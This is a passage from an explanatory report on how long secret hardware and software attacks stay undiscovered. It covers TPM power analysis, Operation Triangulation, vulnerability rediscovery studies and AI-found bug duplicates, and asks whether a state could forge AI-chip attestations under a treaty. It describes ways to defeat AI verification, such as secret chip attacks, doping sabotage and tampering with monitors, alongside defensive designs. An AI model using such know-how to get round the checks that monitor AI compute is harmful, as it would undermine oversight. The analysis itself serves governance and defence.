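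The researchers at the conference also extracted keys from the electromagnetic signals that a TPM gives off while still attached to a computer's motherboard. Most of their attacks were already public, but they announced one "entirely new unpublished attack" against a faster version of RSA. This version does the calculation separately for each of the two secret primes that multiply to give n, then combines the answers using the Chinese remainder theorem. Anyone who learns either prime can work out the private key. The new attack revealed information about the key from a recording of a single operation, so an attacker would not have needed to watch the chip for long.

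A TPM can be set to release secrets only if the computer's software matches expected fingerprints. With a stolen key, the researchers could unlock data and also change the fingerprints that the chip expected. They demonstrated this on BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, and kept it from detecting changes to the BIOS, the program that starts the computer. This is a local version of the problem with stolen attestation keys.

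In *Can the NSA Break Microsoft's BitLocker?*, on Schneier on Security, Schneier did not think the abstract meant that BitLocker was broken. Power analysis works only while the chip is running and has the key inside, so it does not help a spy who steals only a computer's hard drive.

### Who was ahead in 2010

Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun published differential power analysis, the statistical form of the attack, in 1999, more than a decade before the CIA conference. In February 2010, a few weeks before that conference, the chip specialist Christopher Tarnovsky told a public security conference that he had extracted secrets from a TPM made by Infineon. He used a different technique, opening the chip and probing its circuits. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security recalled that the initial research took Tarnovsky about six months and required about $200,000 of laboratory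 equipment. In November 2019 academics published TPM-Fail, which recovered signing keys from two kinds of TPM by timing their operations.

The abstract describes the unpublished attack too briefly for outsiders to tell whether or when academics matched it. The secret lead over academic research may have lasted a few months or many years.

Other documents from the conference suggest that government researchers relied heavily on public work. In 2011 a team studying Apple's devices wrote that American intelligence was "highly dependent on a very small number of security flaws", many of them public, and that Apple eventually fixed them. The Intercept (2015) reports that the team wanted to extract a key that Apple builds into every processor of a given model. With that key, analysts could decrypt the software that starts the device and search it for more flaws.

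The agencies had far more people than a university laboratory. Six researchers produced TEE.fail, while one classified American project on breaking commercial security products had more than 200 staff and $35 million in 2012. The project planned to develop new methods against 50 products by the end of 2013. A bigger team doesn't always break a product first, but it can work on many at once.

The public learned about the conference on 10 March 2015, almost five years after the TPM talk, from documents Edward Snowden had leaked. The CIA declined to comment. EFF, a digital-rights group, thought that Apple had almost certainly not known about the flaws in its products. The documents do not show whether spies ever used the attacks, and nobody has demonstrated the unpublished attack in public. The documents are also incomplete. For a 2012 talk on Apple's next processor, the organisers left out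 the abstract and told interested people to contact a CIA official by secure phone or email. The researchers may have kept their best results out of the documents that Snowden could copy.

### Phones that belonged to security researchers

In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky noticed suspicious activity from several iPhones while monitoring its own office Wi-Fi network. Attackers had broken into the phones of dozens of its senior employees, according to SecurityWeek. Kaspersky named the campaign Operation Triangulation.

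Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), three of the company's researchers, called the attack the most sophisticated they had ever seen. It used four zero-days, flaws that the product's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. The attackers sent an iMessage with a malicious attachment, which the phone processed without showing the user anything. Further steps gave them control over the phone's memory and removed traces of the break-in. A script checked that the phone belonged to the intended victim before loading the spyware.

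Recent iPhones have extra hardware protection around the most sensitive parts of memory. It is supposed to hold even if an attacker can already write to the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The attackers got around it with a function in Apple's own chips that wrote data straight to a chosen address when a program sent the right commands to certain hardware registers.

Apple's software did not use these registers, and Larin found no mention of them in the phone's firmware or Apple's published source code. He worked out that they belonged to the graphics processor, partly because it crashed when he tried to access them. The commands also had to include a value calculated from the data using a special table. Larin and his colleagues first took this for a crude lock, but the hardware expert Hector Martin showed that it was an error-correcting code, which detects and repairs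 corrupted data. Larin and his colleagues concluded that the function gave direct access to the chip's cache, so engineers may have built it for testing.

It is still unknown how the attackers found out about the function, which existed in five generations of Apple's phone chips. They could have experimented, but they would have had to work out what each register did, the right order of commands and the contents of the table. Somebody may have revealed the function by mistake in an earlier software release, or an insider could have told them, though no public evidence of an insider has appeared. Independent researchers do not seem to have reported the function before Kaspersky caught somebody using it. Unlike the typewriter bugs, it was in phones that anyone could buy, so access to a device is not always enough for researchers to find such a function, at least when the maker keeps the design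 secret.

The attackers were exposed because they chose victims who, unlike most phone owners, recorded network traffic and analysed malware for a living. The public learned of the campaign in June 2023. iTnews' *"Forgotten" debugging registers enabled Triangulation exploit against iPhones* reports that Apple blocked the hardware function in July by adding the relevant addresses to a list of restricted memory. The researchers published the details of the function on 27 December.

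### Claims about who did it

On 1 June 2023, the day Kaspersky announced the attack, Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) accused the NSA of infecting several thousand iPhones, including phones used by diplomats, and accused Apple of helping. Apple said it had never worked with a government to put a backdoor in its products. Kaspersky did not blame any particular state.

The attack is weak evidence that Apple helped the attackers. An undocumented function that defeats a security feature looks suspicious, but chipmakers often build in test functions, and the attack shows only that somebody learned how to use this one.

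More evidence about the attackers' tools appeared in March 2026, when Google and the phone-security company iVerify described an iPhone hacking kit called Coruna. The kit contained 23 exploits, code that takes advantage of flaws, and could attack phones running versions of Apple's software released from 2019 to 2023. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports that Google first saw fragments of it in February 2025, in an attack by a customer of an unnamed surveillance company. Other attackers later used it to target visitors to websites in Ukraine and to steal money in China.

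Security Affairs' *Google uncovers Coruna iOS Exploit Kit targeting iOS 13–17.2.1* reports that two of Coruna's exploits relied on flaws also used in Triangulation. This proved little by itself, since the flaws had been public since 2023 and others had written their own exploits for them. Larin and his colleagues then compared the code and concluded in Kaspersky's *Coruna* that one exploit is an updated version of the one used in Triangulation, and that all five of the kit's kernel exploits come from the same framework.

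The old exploit had gained checks for an operating system and processors that Apple released in late 2023, months after Apple had fixed the flaws the exploit depended on. The checks were useless to that exploit, but the kit's newer exploits needed them. The most likely explanation is that the developers rebuilt all of their exploits from shared source code. Someone who had only copied the published flaws would have had no reason to add the checks.

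Rocky Cole, a cofounder of iVerify, told *Wired* that the Coruna kit resembled tools that others had publicly attributed to the American government. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes his remark and a TechCrunch report in which two anonymous former employees of the American defence contractor L3Harris said that its hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of Coruna.

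If these accounts and the code analysis are all correct, Triangulation probably used tools from an American contractor. That would not show that the NSA attacked Kaspersky, because Trenchant made its products for the American government and selected allies, and the customer could have been another agency or country. The evidence makes the FSB's claim about the NSA more plausible than it was in 2023, but it does not support the claim that Apple took part.

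### The manager who sold exploits

Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, was a general manager at Trenchant. He stole at least eight exploits or parts of exploits between April 2022 and June 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Former US Defense Contractor Executive Admits to Selling Exploits to Russia*. He sold them for cryptocurrency to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government among its customers. Prosecutors did not name the broker, but CyberScoop reports that details read out in court pointed to Operation Zero.

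Williams signed written contracts with the broker that included extra payments for technical support. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and on 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts his employer's loss at $35 million. A federal prosecutor said the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices. Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports his lawyer's statement that he had sold only the products he believed "least likely to create harm".

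Some people suspect that Coruna escaped through Williams, which is plausible but unproven. The dates allow it, because he was still stealing exploits when Google first saw the kit. However, prosecutors did not identify the eight components when they announced his sentence, and nobody has publicly traced the kit from him to the surveillance company's customer.

Whether or not Williams supplied Coruna, his case shows that an insider can betray a secret attack without making it public. Williams went to a buyer, rather than to a newspaper or the maker as a whistleblower might. The buyer also wanted the flaws to stay secret, since an exploit loses much of its value once the maker fixes the flaw. Apple's customers were therefore no safer, and more people could now attack them.

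Coruna became public because people used it carelessly and against many victims. The Triangulation attackers had checked each target, but later users put exploits on websites and waited for visitors. At one site they left a debugging version of the kit, which revealed its name and the developers' names for the exploits. By November 2026, criminals were spreading related tools through online advertisements. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) tied more than 480 advertising domains to one such operation, which tried to steal passwords and cryptocurrency from people in over 47 countries.

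### How far ahead secret research has been

The history of differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers, gives an idea of how long a government can stay ahead of public research. It involves encrypting pairs of similar messages and studying how the differences between them carry through. IBM's designers knew about the method in 1974, while they were developing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an American government cipher. They strengthened DES against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990, and Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had discovered it earlier.

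The British codebreaking agency GCHQ was also first to public-key cryptography, and made its work public in 1997.

| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by outsiders | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 at the latest, at IBM | 1990, Biham and Shamir | At least 16 years |
| The idea of public-key encryption | 1970, James Ellis at GCHQ | 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman | 6 years |
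| The method now called RSA | 1973, Clifford Cocks at GCHQ | 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman | 4 years |
| The key exchange now called Diffie–Hellman | 1974, Malcolm Williamson at GCHQ | 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 2 years |

These leads probably overstate the advantage that governments have today. Few academics worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, but several university groups now compete to break each new generation of secure processors. Most of the attacks in the 2010 abstract were already public, which is consistent with this view. Triangulation is evidence against it, because the attackers used a hardware function that no outsider had yet described.

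The four leads also involve ideas that mathematicians could work out on paper. An attack on a chip may depend on confidential design documents, which academics can't derive from first principles. The cryptographic record is therefore a poor guide to how long a state could keep a hardware attack secret.

### The attacks nobody has found

The number of known cases doesn't show that secret hardware attacks are rare or that they eventually come out. If outsiders eventually learn about a share p of all such attacks and they know of three, the best estimate of the total is 3/p, which is six if half of all attacks come out and 300 if only one in a hundred does. We can't calculate p from the known cases alone, because that also requires a count of the attacks that never came out.

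The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. They came out because an ally found a similar bug, a contractor copied secret documents, and attackers picked victims who could analyse malware. An attacker who avoided such accidents would be missing from the record, so the record probably overrepresents careless operations.

A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a place is clean. The technician who X-rayed the embassy's typewriters in 1978 found no bugs, although several were already there. Estimates of how long attacks last are also unreliable, because they cover only attacks that were discovered. The typewriter bugs lasted about eight years, but the average leaves out any undiscovered attack that began in the same year and is still running.

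## How often outsiders rediscover a flaw that someone keeps secret

Estimating how long a flaw usually stays secret requires a list that includes flaws nobody else has found, and people who keep such lists rarely share them. RAND, an American research institute, obtained one. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) analysed its 207 zero-day exploits, which a private group of vulnerability researchers had collected between 2002 and 2016. A few months later, a Harvard team studied the same question using public bug records and found much higher rates of rediscovery. Both studies were about software.

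### RAND's private collection

Ablon and Bogart called the group BUSBY to protect its anonymity. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so its collection is a reasonable stand-in for a state's stockpile. BUSBY held back 20 to 30 exploits too sensitive to share, so the collection is incomplete.

Three analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw, searching the web and public databases for signs that somebody else had published it. They counted a flaw as found even if the person who posted it thought it was an ordinary bug.

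To calculate a rediscovery rate, Ablon and Bogart imagined an owner who checks the stockpile at regular intervals and throws out whatever has become public. The owner would discard 5.7% of the stockpile in a typical year with yearly checks, and under 1% at each check if they came every 90 days. Over the whole period, about 40% of the exploits became public. BUSBY had disclosed eight of these, so other people had found about 36% of the total.

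Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before someone else publishes the flaw behind it. Many of the flaws were still secret, so they extrapolated by assuming a constant risk of discovery. They estimated that risk at 0.145 a year, or about one in seven, which gives an average of 1/0.145, or 6.9 years.

RAND's press release gave the 5.7% and the 6.9 years together, but they describe different things. If outsiders found a constant 5.7% of flaws each year, the average flaw would last about 17 years, not 6.9. Much of the difference probably comes from which exploits each calculation includes. The estimate of 6.9 years uses 127 exploits with known dates. It leaves out the stockpile's flaws in products that nobody maintained any more, flaws that programmers had removed by accident while rewriting code, and flaws whose status BUSBY wasn't sure of.

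### How long a secret might last

If outsiders find a share p of secret flaws every year, the chance that a given flaw stays private for n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 5.7% a year, the chance of staying private for five years is 0.943⁵, or about 75%. At 15%, which is close to the risk RAND fitted to its 127 exploits, the chance is about 44%.

A state could improve its odds of keeping at least one flaw secret by holding several. If three flaws are independent and each has a 75% chance of staying secret, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

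| Assumption | One flaw stays private for five years | At least one of three does |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders find 5.7% a year | 75% | 98% |
| Outsiders find 15% a year | 44% | 83% |
| RAND's estimate from the 127 dated exploits | 50% | 88% |

The last row is the best guide to BUSBY's experience because it tracks individual flaws from the date they were discovered. It also shows that the 5.7% figure understates the risk that outsiders would rediscover a secret flaw.

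The right-hand column is probably too optimistic, because flaws are often not independent. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when somebody publishes a flaw, others rush to search the same part of the code. Flaws can also share a cause. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all relied on deterministic memory encryption, so a chipmaker that replaced it could stop all three. If three flaws always came out together, holding all three would be no better than holding one.

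A constant 5.7% a year also implies that outsiders would find 56% of flaws within 14 years, compared with the 40% in RAND's data. This gap mostly reflects the age of the collection, so it is little evidence that discovery slows down once outsiders have found the easy flaws. BUSBY kept adding exploits throughout the period, and by the cut-off date in March 2016 they were only six or seven years old on average. At 5.7% a year, outsiders should have found about a third of exploits that old, which is close to the 36% they did find.

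The dated exploits provide somewhat better evidence of a slowdown. Outsiders published 26 of the 127 within a year of BUSBY finding them. In each of the next four years, they published about a tenth of those that remained. However, the numbers are small, and Ablon and Bogart judged that the risk was fairly constant over time.

### Harvard's public records

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often two parties independently reported the same flaw to a software maker. The October 2017 revision covers 2,679 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical.

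| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws with more than one finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures leave out some rediscoveries. Once a maker publishes a fix, anyone else who had found the flaw has little reason to report it, so the count covers only the time between the first report and the fix. Some makers also don't record duplicates. For example, two groups found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one of them in its records.

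The first edition, from July 2017, put the overall rate at 15 to 20%. CyberSecPolitics' *Something is very wrong with Belfer bug* (2017), a post on a security blog, objected that the Harvard team had misread Chrome's records by counting merged reports as rediscoveries, since a merger does not show that two people found the same flaw. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, accepted that many of the duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice. They also withdrew a claim that rediscovery of the NSA's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

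The team then checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and limited the sample to versions that Google had released to the general public. The number of flaws with duplicates fell from 468 to 195. But the total also fell, from 3,397 to 1,798, so the rate dropped only from about 14% to 10.8%.

### Why the two studies disagree

RAND measured how often the public found a flaw that a skilled private group was keeping secret, while the Harvard team measured how often any two parties reported the same flaw. Many of the flaws that people report to makers are fairly easy to find, which makes them more likely to have several finders. Bugcrowd, which runs reward schemes for reporting flaws, gave the Harvard team figures that fit this explanation. Researchers rediscovered 16.9% of the flaws in its most severe category, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two.

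The Harvard percentages also cover only the time between a flaw's report and its fix, which is often much less than a year, so they are not yearly rates for a flaw that its finder never reports. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month. It is unknown whether the rate would have stayed that high without a fix.

Critics of the RAND study mostly object that nobody outside RAND can check its data. Risk Based Security, a company that compiles records of software flaws, made this point in a 2017 article published by Flashpoint. It also doubted the result because the rediscovery rate ranged from under 1% to 40%, depending on the interval. This objection is weak, because more flaws will come out in 14 years than in 90 days. The company added that RAND probably knew when the second finder published a flaw but not when that person found it, so the true gap between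 the two discoveries could be shorter.

In another post, CyberSecPolitics (2017) defended RAND's result, arguing that 5% a year matches the experience of people who look for flaws professionally, while 20% would seem wrong to them. CyberSecPolitics still preferred Harvard's practice of publishing its data, which had let critics find the mistakes.

RAND's collection is the closer match for a state's secrets, but Ablon acknowledged in CyberScoop's *Zero-day study* that she and Bogart could count only discoveries that became public. One of BUSBY's flaws would still count as secret if another government had found it and kept quiet, or if the finder had sold it to a broker or lived under a law that directs flaws to the government. The real rediscovery rate must therefore be at least as high as the published one, and could be much higher.

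Herr and colleagues mention a small sample from a government stockpile. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools that used five serious flaws, and someone else had already discovered one of them. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20%, but five flaws are too few for a reliable estimate, and outsiders don't know what the rest of the stockpile contained.

### Duplicate reports in the age of AI

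Both studies predate AI models that can search code for flaws. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a developer of the Linux operating system's kernel, as saying that the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and was now getting five to ten a day. Most of the new reports were correct. Duplicates, in which different people reported the same flaw, arrived daily, which he said had "never happened before".

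Other developers described the same thing that spring. Lang (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw to the software company Red Hat while the first report was still confidential. In the same online discussion, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) said that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaws within the few days it took to merge a fix.

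In response, the Linux kernel's developers now tell people to treat any flaw they found with AI as already public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, "often on the same day" (Linux kernel documentation, *Security bugs*). Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, attributed the duplication to "different people finding the same things with the same tools" (GamingOnLinux, 2026).

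Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told The Register that roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates (*AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*). If he meant 30% of reports, 100 reports would describe 70 different flaws, and at most 30 of those flaws (43%) would have had more than one finder. The share would be lower if some flaws were reported more than twice. Even a share well below 43% would exceed the 12.7% in the Harvard study, but the two counts cover different software and Robinson's figure is approximate.

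ROI AI (2026), a seller of AI security services, disagreed that duplicates are common, saying it had seen little evidence of them. It had sent about a dozen reports to one large project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. If 30% of that project's reports were duplicates, a set of twelve would contain none only about one time in 70. This suggests that the rate differs between projects, unless the maintainers had not yet replied. The company also has a commercial interest in presenting AI-generated reports as useful.

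The Linux reports are good evidence that flaws ordinary AI searches can find no longer stay secret for long. They are weaker evidence about flaws that a specialist team finds by other means, because they mostly show how much the results of similar tools overlap. Someone would have to repeat RAND's study with recent data to measure the effect of AI searches on a government's stockpile and see whether outsiders are now rediscovering old secret flaws faster.

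### What this means for hardware

None of these figures measures how often two groups independently discover the same physical attack on a chip. Ablon and Bogart say their collection does not fully represent hardware, and the Harvard team studied only software projects.

The closest case in the Harvard data is a flaw that let attackers run their own code in Qualcomm's secure execution environment, a protected area in the company's phone chips. Both Qualcomm and the researcher Gal Beniamini found it. The flaw was in the hardware feature's software, so finding it did not require opening a chip or tapping its wires. Two teams also found Foreshadow, an attack on secure hardware, and reported it to Intel within three weeks of each other, but it too was a software attack.

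WireTap and Battering RAM, which two teams developed independently, are closer to a physical example of rediscovery. But measuring the rate of rediscovery would require a dated list of hardware attacks that their owners had kept secret, similar to BUSBY's collection of exploits.

Physical attacks may stay secret for longer than software flaws. Thousands of people can run the same AI model on the same public code, but anyone attacking a memory bus still has to buy a server, build or order an interposer, and make it work. A completely new type of attack may be especially hard to rediscover. CyberSecPolitics (2018) expected independent discovery of whole new classes of flaw to be extremely rare, but knew of no published research on how often it happens. It added that researchers guard such discoveries more closely than almost anything else.

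On the other hand, hardware researchers have fewer targets. Only a few companies make the processors that matter for cloud computing or AI, while software researchers are spread over far more programs. Two hardware teams may therefore be more likely to try the same idea on the same chip.

A hardware flaw can also remain exploitable after it stops being secret, because a chip's circuits stay the same after it is sold. In software, programmers rewriting code had accidentally removed 21 of BUSBY's flaws from current versions. Rediscovery of a hardware flaw would warn a verifier to stop trusting the affected chips, but the prover could keep using the attack until the verifier did so.

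AI may help outsiders sooner rediscover secret attacks that depend on firmware, the software built into a chip or device. Shen and Qin reverse-engineered AMD's firmware before they extracted its root seed, and The Register's article includes a warning that AI can analyse programs even without their source code. If AI makes reverse-engineering much easier, outsiders may rediscover firmware flaws about as quickly as Linux bugs, while attacks that rely on probes and circuit boards remain secret for longer.

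## Whether a rival state's hardware attacks on AI verification would be published

No international agreement yet relies on AI chips to report how their owners use them, so there is no record of attacks on such a system. If the United States and China signed one and either government found a way to forge the reports, its attack team would almost certainly keep quiet. Independent researchers anywhere might find the same flaw and publish it without knowing that anyone was using it. The attack would probably become public only if these researchers could study the hardware and were free to publish, or if somebody leaked it.

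### What a cheating state would lose

A method of forging attestations works only until the verifier learns of it. Criminals and spies can often keep using a flaw after it is published, because many of their targets are slow to install fixes. A state cheating on a treaty has only one target, the verifier, which employs people to read the research.

The argument is weaker for a government that is keeping the agreement. Both sides might use the same chips, and its rival could then exploit any flaw left unrepaired, so the government has a good reason to get the flaw fixed. But it might want to keep the option of cheating later, or to use the flaw for ordinary spying. If it learned of the flaw from an agent inside the rival's programme, it would face the same disclosure dilemma as the governments that knew about Iran's hidden plants.

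### Disclosure rules in China and the United States

Since 1 September 2021, Chinese regulations have controlled what people may do with newly found flaws in network products, including hardware. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, summarise the main duties:

- A company that supplies a product must report any flaw in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days.
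- Researchers may not publish a flaw until the supplier has acted to fix it. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must assess the flaw jointly with the supplier and report it to two ministries, which then take charge of publication.
- Researchers may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the supplier.

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) found that the industry ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and a national response centre. The centre's partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. That service also runs a separate database, to which 151 security companies supply at least 1,955 software flaws a year.

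Lawyers and analysts disagree about who must report within two days. Duan and Xie apply the deadline to suppliers and say the rules only encourage others to report. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, applies it to network operators as well. Cary and Del Rosso think the deadline also covers researchers who find flaws in other companies' products. They cite the regulators' decision to suspend a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, which had failed to report a serious flaw in the widely used software Log4j.

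Even the narrowest reading of the two-day rule would give the Chinese government early access to many flaws. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the rule covers companies that do business in China, so a researcher who privately warns a chipmaker may also be warning the ministry. Shen and Qin told AMD about their firmware attack 126 days before they published it. If AMD followed the rule, the ministry knew about the attack roughly four months before the public did. The same would apply to flaws that Western universities report to chipmakers.

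Shorter delays would reduce this head start. Google's Project Zero, which looks for zero-days, will cut its disclosure window to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). But hardware researchers may not adopt such short windows, because chipmakers can rarely repair a circuit in 30 days.

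China's ban on publishing flaws before they are fixed could be especially restrictive for physical attacks. Intel and AMD have said they don't plan to fix flaws like the ones behind TEE.fail. Under a strict reading of the Chinese rules, a researcher who found such a flaw would therefore need permission from two ministries to publish it.

The United States has no comparable duty for private researchers, but its government can also withhold flaws. Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process* explains that under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw they know about or keep it for use against adversaries. Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that the process has to change because AI is about to produce a great many new flaws. American officials may also soon see more of these flaws early, because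 a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle coordinates searches for them with AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a law firm's guide, describes participation as voluntary.

A government that set out to defeat an AI treaty would classify the project from the start, and neither Chinese nor American disclosure rules would affect it. The rules matter because they could stop an independent researcher who happens to find the same flaw from exposing it. China's rules are much more likely to do this because they bind researchers, while the American process binds only the government.

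### Attacks that Chinese researchers have published

The 2021 rules have not stopped Chinese academics from publishing attacks on secure hardware. Shen and Qin, who work at a state institution, published an attack that a cheating state would want to use.

An earlier example is SmashEx, an attack on Intel's SGX that Cui, Yu and colleagues published in 2021. Two of the five researchers worked at China's National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the military. The team had done the work before the rules took effect. *KingsGuard* (2026), a paper on protecting data in flawed enclaves, cites SmashEx. In 2022 a mostly Chinese team published PMU-Spill, which uses a processor's performance counters to extract secrets. *AEX-NStep* (2025), which describes another attack on SGX, cites PMU-Spill.

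These cases show that China does not suppress everything its researchers find, even when a finding would help a state cheat. But all three attacks run as software, so the cases are weaker evidence about whether physical attacks would be published. They also can't show what the government has held back. If it let universities publish most of their work but kept a few of the best attacks secret, the published literature would look much the same.

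Chinese researchers have been an important source of reports on security flaws worldwide, but the Chinese and American governments have both made it harder for them to share what they find. In 2017 China stopped its experts from travelling to foreign hacking contests, where they had been revealing flaws for prize money. Cary and Del Rosso also cite research showing that American trade restrictions led to far fewer reports from the Chinese companies subject to them.

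### Equipment that universities cannot buy

The TEE.fail team attacked processors that anyone can buy, but a treaty's monitoring devices might exist only in guarded data centres and a few government laboratories, which would leave university researchers with nothing to practise on. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a cheating state could build replicas, practise on them in secret, and use only the attacks that worked reliably.

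The parties could fix much of this by publishing the designs and selling copies. One proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would put a monitoring processor beside each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, with an open-source design that both sides' experts could study. Baker and colleagues also want developers to create open, heavily vetted designs for the security features inside AI chips. Several projects already publish designs for security chips, and some commercial products, such as Chromebooks, use them (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*).

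Open designs would also help attackers, but a major government could probably reverse-engineer a device in its own building anyway, so secrecy would mainly hinder outside researchers.

A published design can't show whether somebody altered a particular chip in the factory. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only its doping, the traces of other elements that give each part of the silicon its electrical behaviour. Because the layout stayed the same, even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. Baker and colleagues list checking a finished chip against its published design as an unsolved problem. If a state altered only the chips in its own data centres, academics who bought unaltered copies would find nothing.

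### An attack with no victim

Outsiders discovered Operation Triangulation because the attackers broke into phones whose owners could record and analyse the attack. A state cheating on an AI agreement would instead attack its own machines, and the deceived verifier would have only a valid signature to examine.

This is probably the best reason to expect such an attack to stay secret. It applies most clearly to security features inside the AI chips. If the verifier instead installs its own network taps and sensors, the state has to tamper with the verifier's equipment, and the verifier can look for evidence. Cankaya suggests making some components easy to swap, so that inspectors can send one to a laboratory at short notice.

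The state might object to letting equipment leave, possibly for an honest reason. A network tap handles confidential data, so the state would fear that the verifier had hidden a copy of that data inside. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on which parts inspectors could remove and how to wipe them. Even if inspectors caught a tampered device, they would probably report it confidentially, so the public might not hear about the method for years.

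### Faster searches by both sides

AI is already changing how quickly people find and exploit flaws, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). This seems to favour publication, as the duplicate Linux reports suggest, but attackers have the same tools. An article presented in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes such capabilities emerging in both the United States and China.

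If AI speeds up both a state's discovery of attacks and outsiders' publication of them, the two effects could offset each other. If a state finds *a* new attacks a year and outsiders take an average of *L* years to publish each one, the state will hold about *a* × *L* secret attacks at any time. For example, if it finds two a year and each stays secret for five years, it holds ten. If AI doubles the speed of both sides, the state finds four a year, each stays secret for two and a half years, and it still holds ten.

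Individual attacks would nevertheless become less dependable. Assuming the risk of discovery is constant over time, the chance that outsiders would publish a given attack during a four-month violation would rise from about 6% to 12%. This might make a state with only one attack hesitate, though a state with ten could accept the risk.

AI is unlikely to speed up the two sides equally. A physical attack still requires a device, so if only governments can get the treaty's hardware, AI will mostly help governments.

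### Designs that expect secret attacks

Since a verifier can't count on the best attacks being published, several proposals try to ensure that one secret attack isn't enough to defeat verification. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers, so a state that could forge reports from its chips would still have to get past network taps, power meters and its own employees.

The layers are less independent than they appear. Both the taps and the sensors rely on small, trusted groups of computers to analyse their data, so a hidden flaw in those computers could defeat two layers at once. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They recommend red teaming, in which friendly experts try to break a system before anyone relies on it, and suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or entrants in a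 public contest could do it. Intelligence agencies have the most relevant skills but also a reason to keep their best discoveries secret, so a credible programme would need some teams that are free to publish.

Cankaya works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. His proposal starts from the assumption that two rival states will never fully trust the same complex chip. He quotes a review of three decades of work on nuclear verification, which concluded that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". His system would work as follows:

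1. Simple taps with no software on them record the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. They send the verifier only hashes, short fingerprints that don't reveal the data.
2. The state keeps the original data.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the state must feed the matching data into a sealed auditing facility inside its data centre.
4. At least three sets of computers in the facility re-run the work. The state trusts one set, the verifier another and a third party the last. No result leaves until all of them agree.

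Both sides would need to inspect only simple parts, such as the glass splitters that copy a light signal into two fibres. If one set of computers had a secret flaw, its results would disagree with the other set's, which would trigger an investigation. To cheat, the state would have to make the verifier's computers and the third party's give the same false answer every time. The fast machines that re-run AI work would receive the inputs but not the answer the state had claimed, and a much simpler computer would compare the results.

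Cankaya's argument relies on a model from cryptography called the covert adversary, a cheat who is willing to break the rules only if he expects to get away with it. Checks deter him if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If a state would lose twenty times as much from being caught as it hoped to gain, any chance of detection above 5% should be enough to deter it. Unlike an ordinary hacker, who can fail a hundred times and try again, a state violating a treaty may be exposed by a single failed attempt.

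The system's weak point is that a failed check doesn't prove cheating. A mismatch could come from a deliberate attack, a faulty memory chip or a bug in the auditing software. Accepting every excuse would make cheating safe, but the agreement won't last if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms and agree beforehand how to investigate failed checks. He leaves the details open and presents the whole system as a working draft for experts to criticise. The system also depends on guards and inspections to keep the state from rewiring the equipment.

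### Thirty whistleblowers

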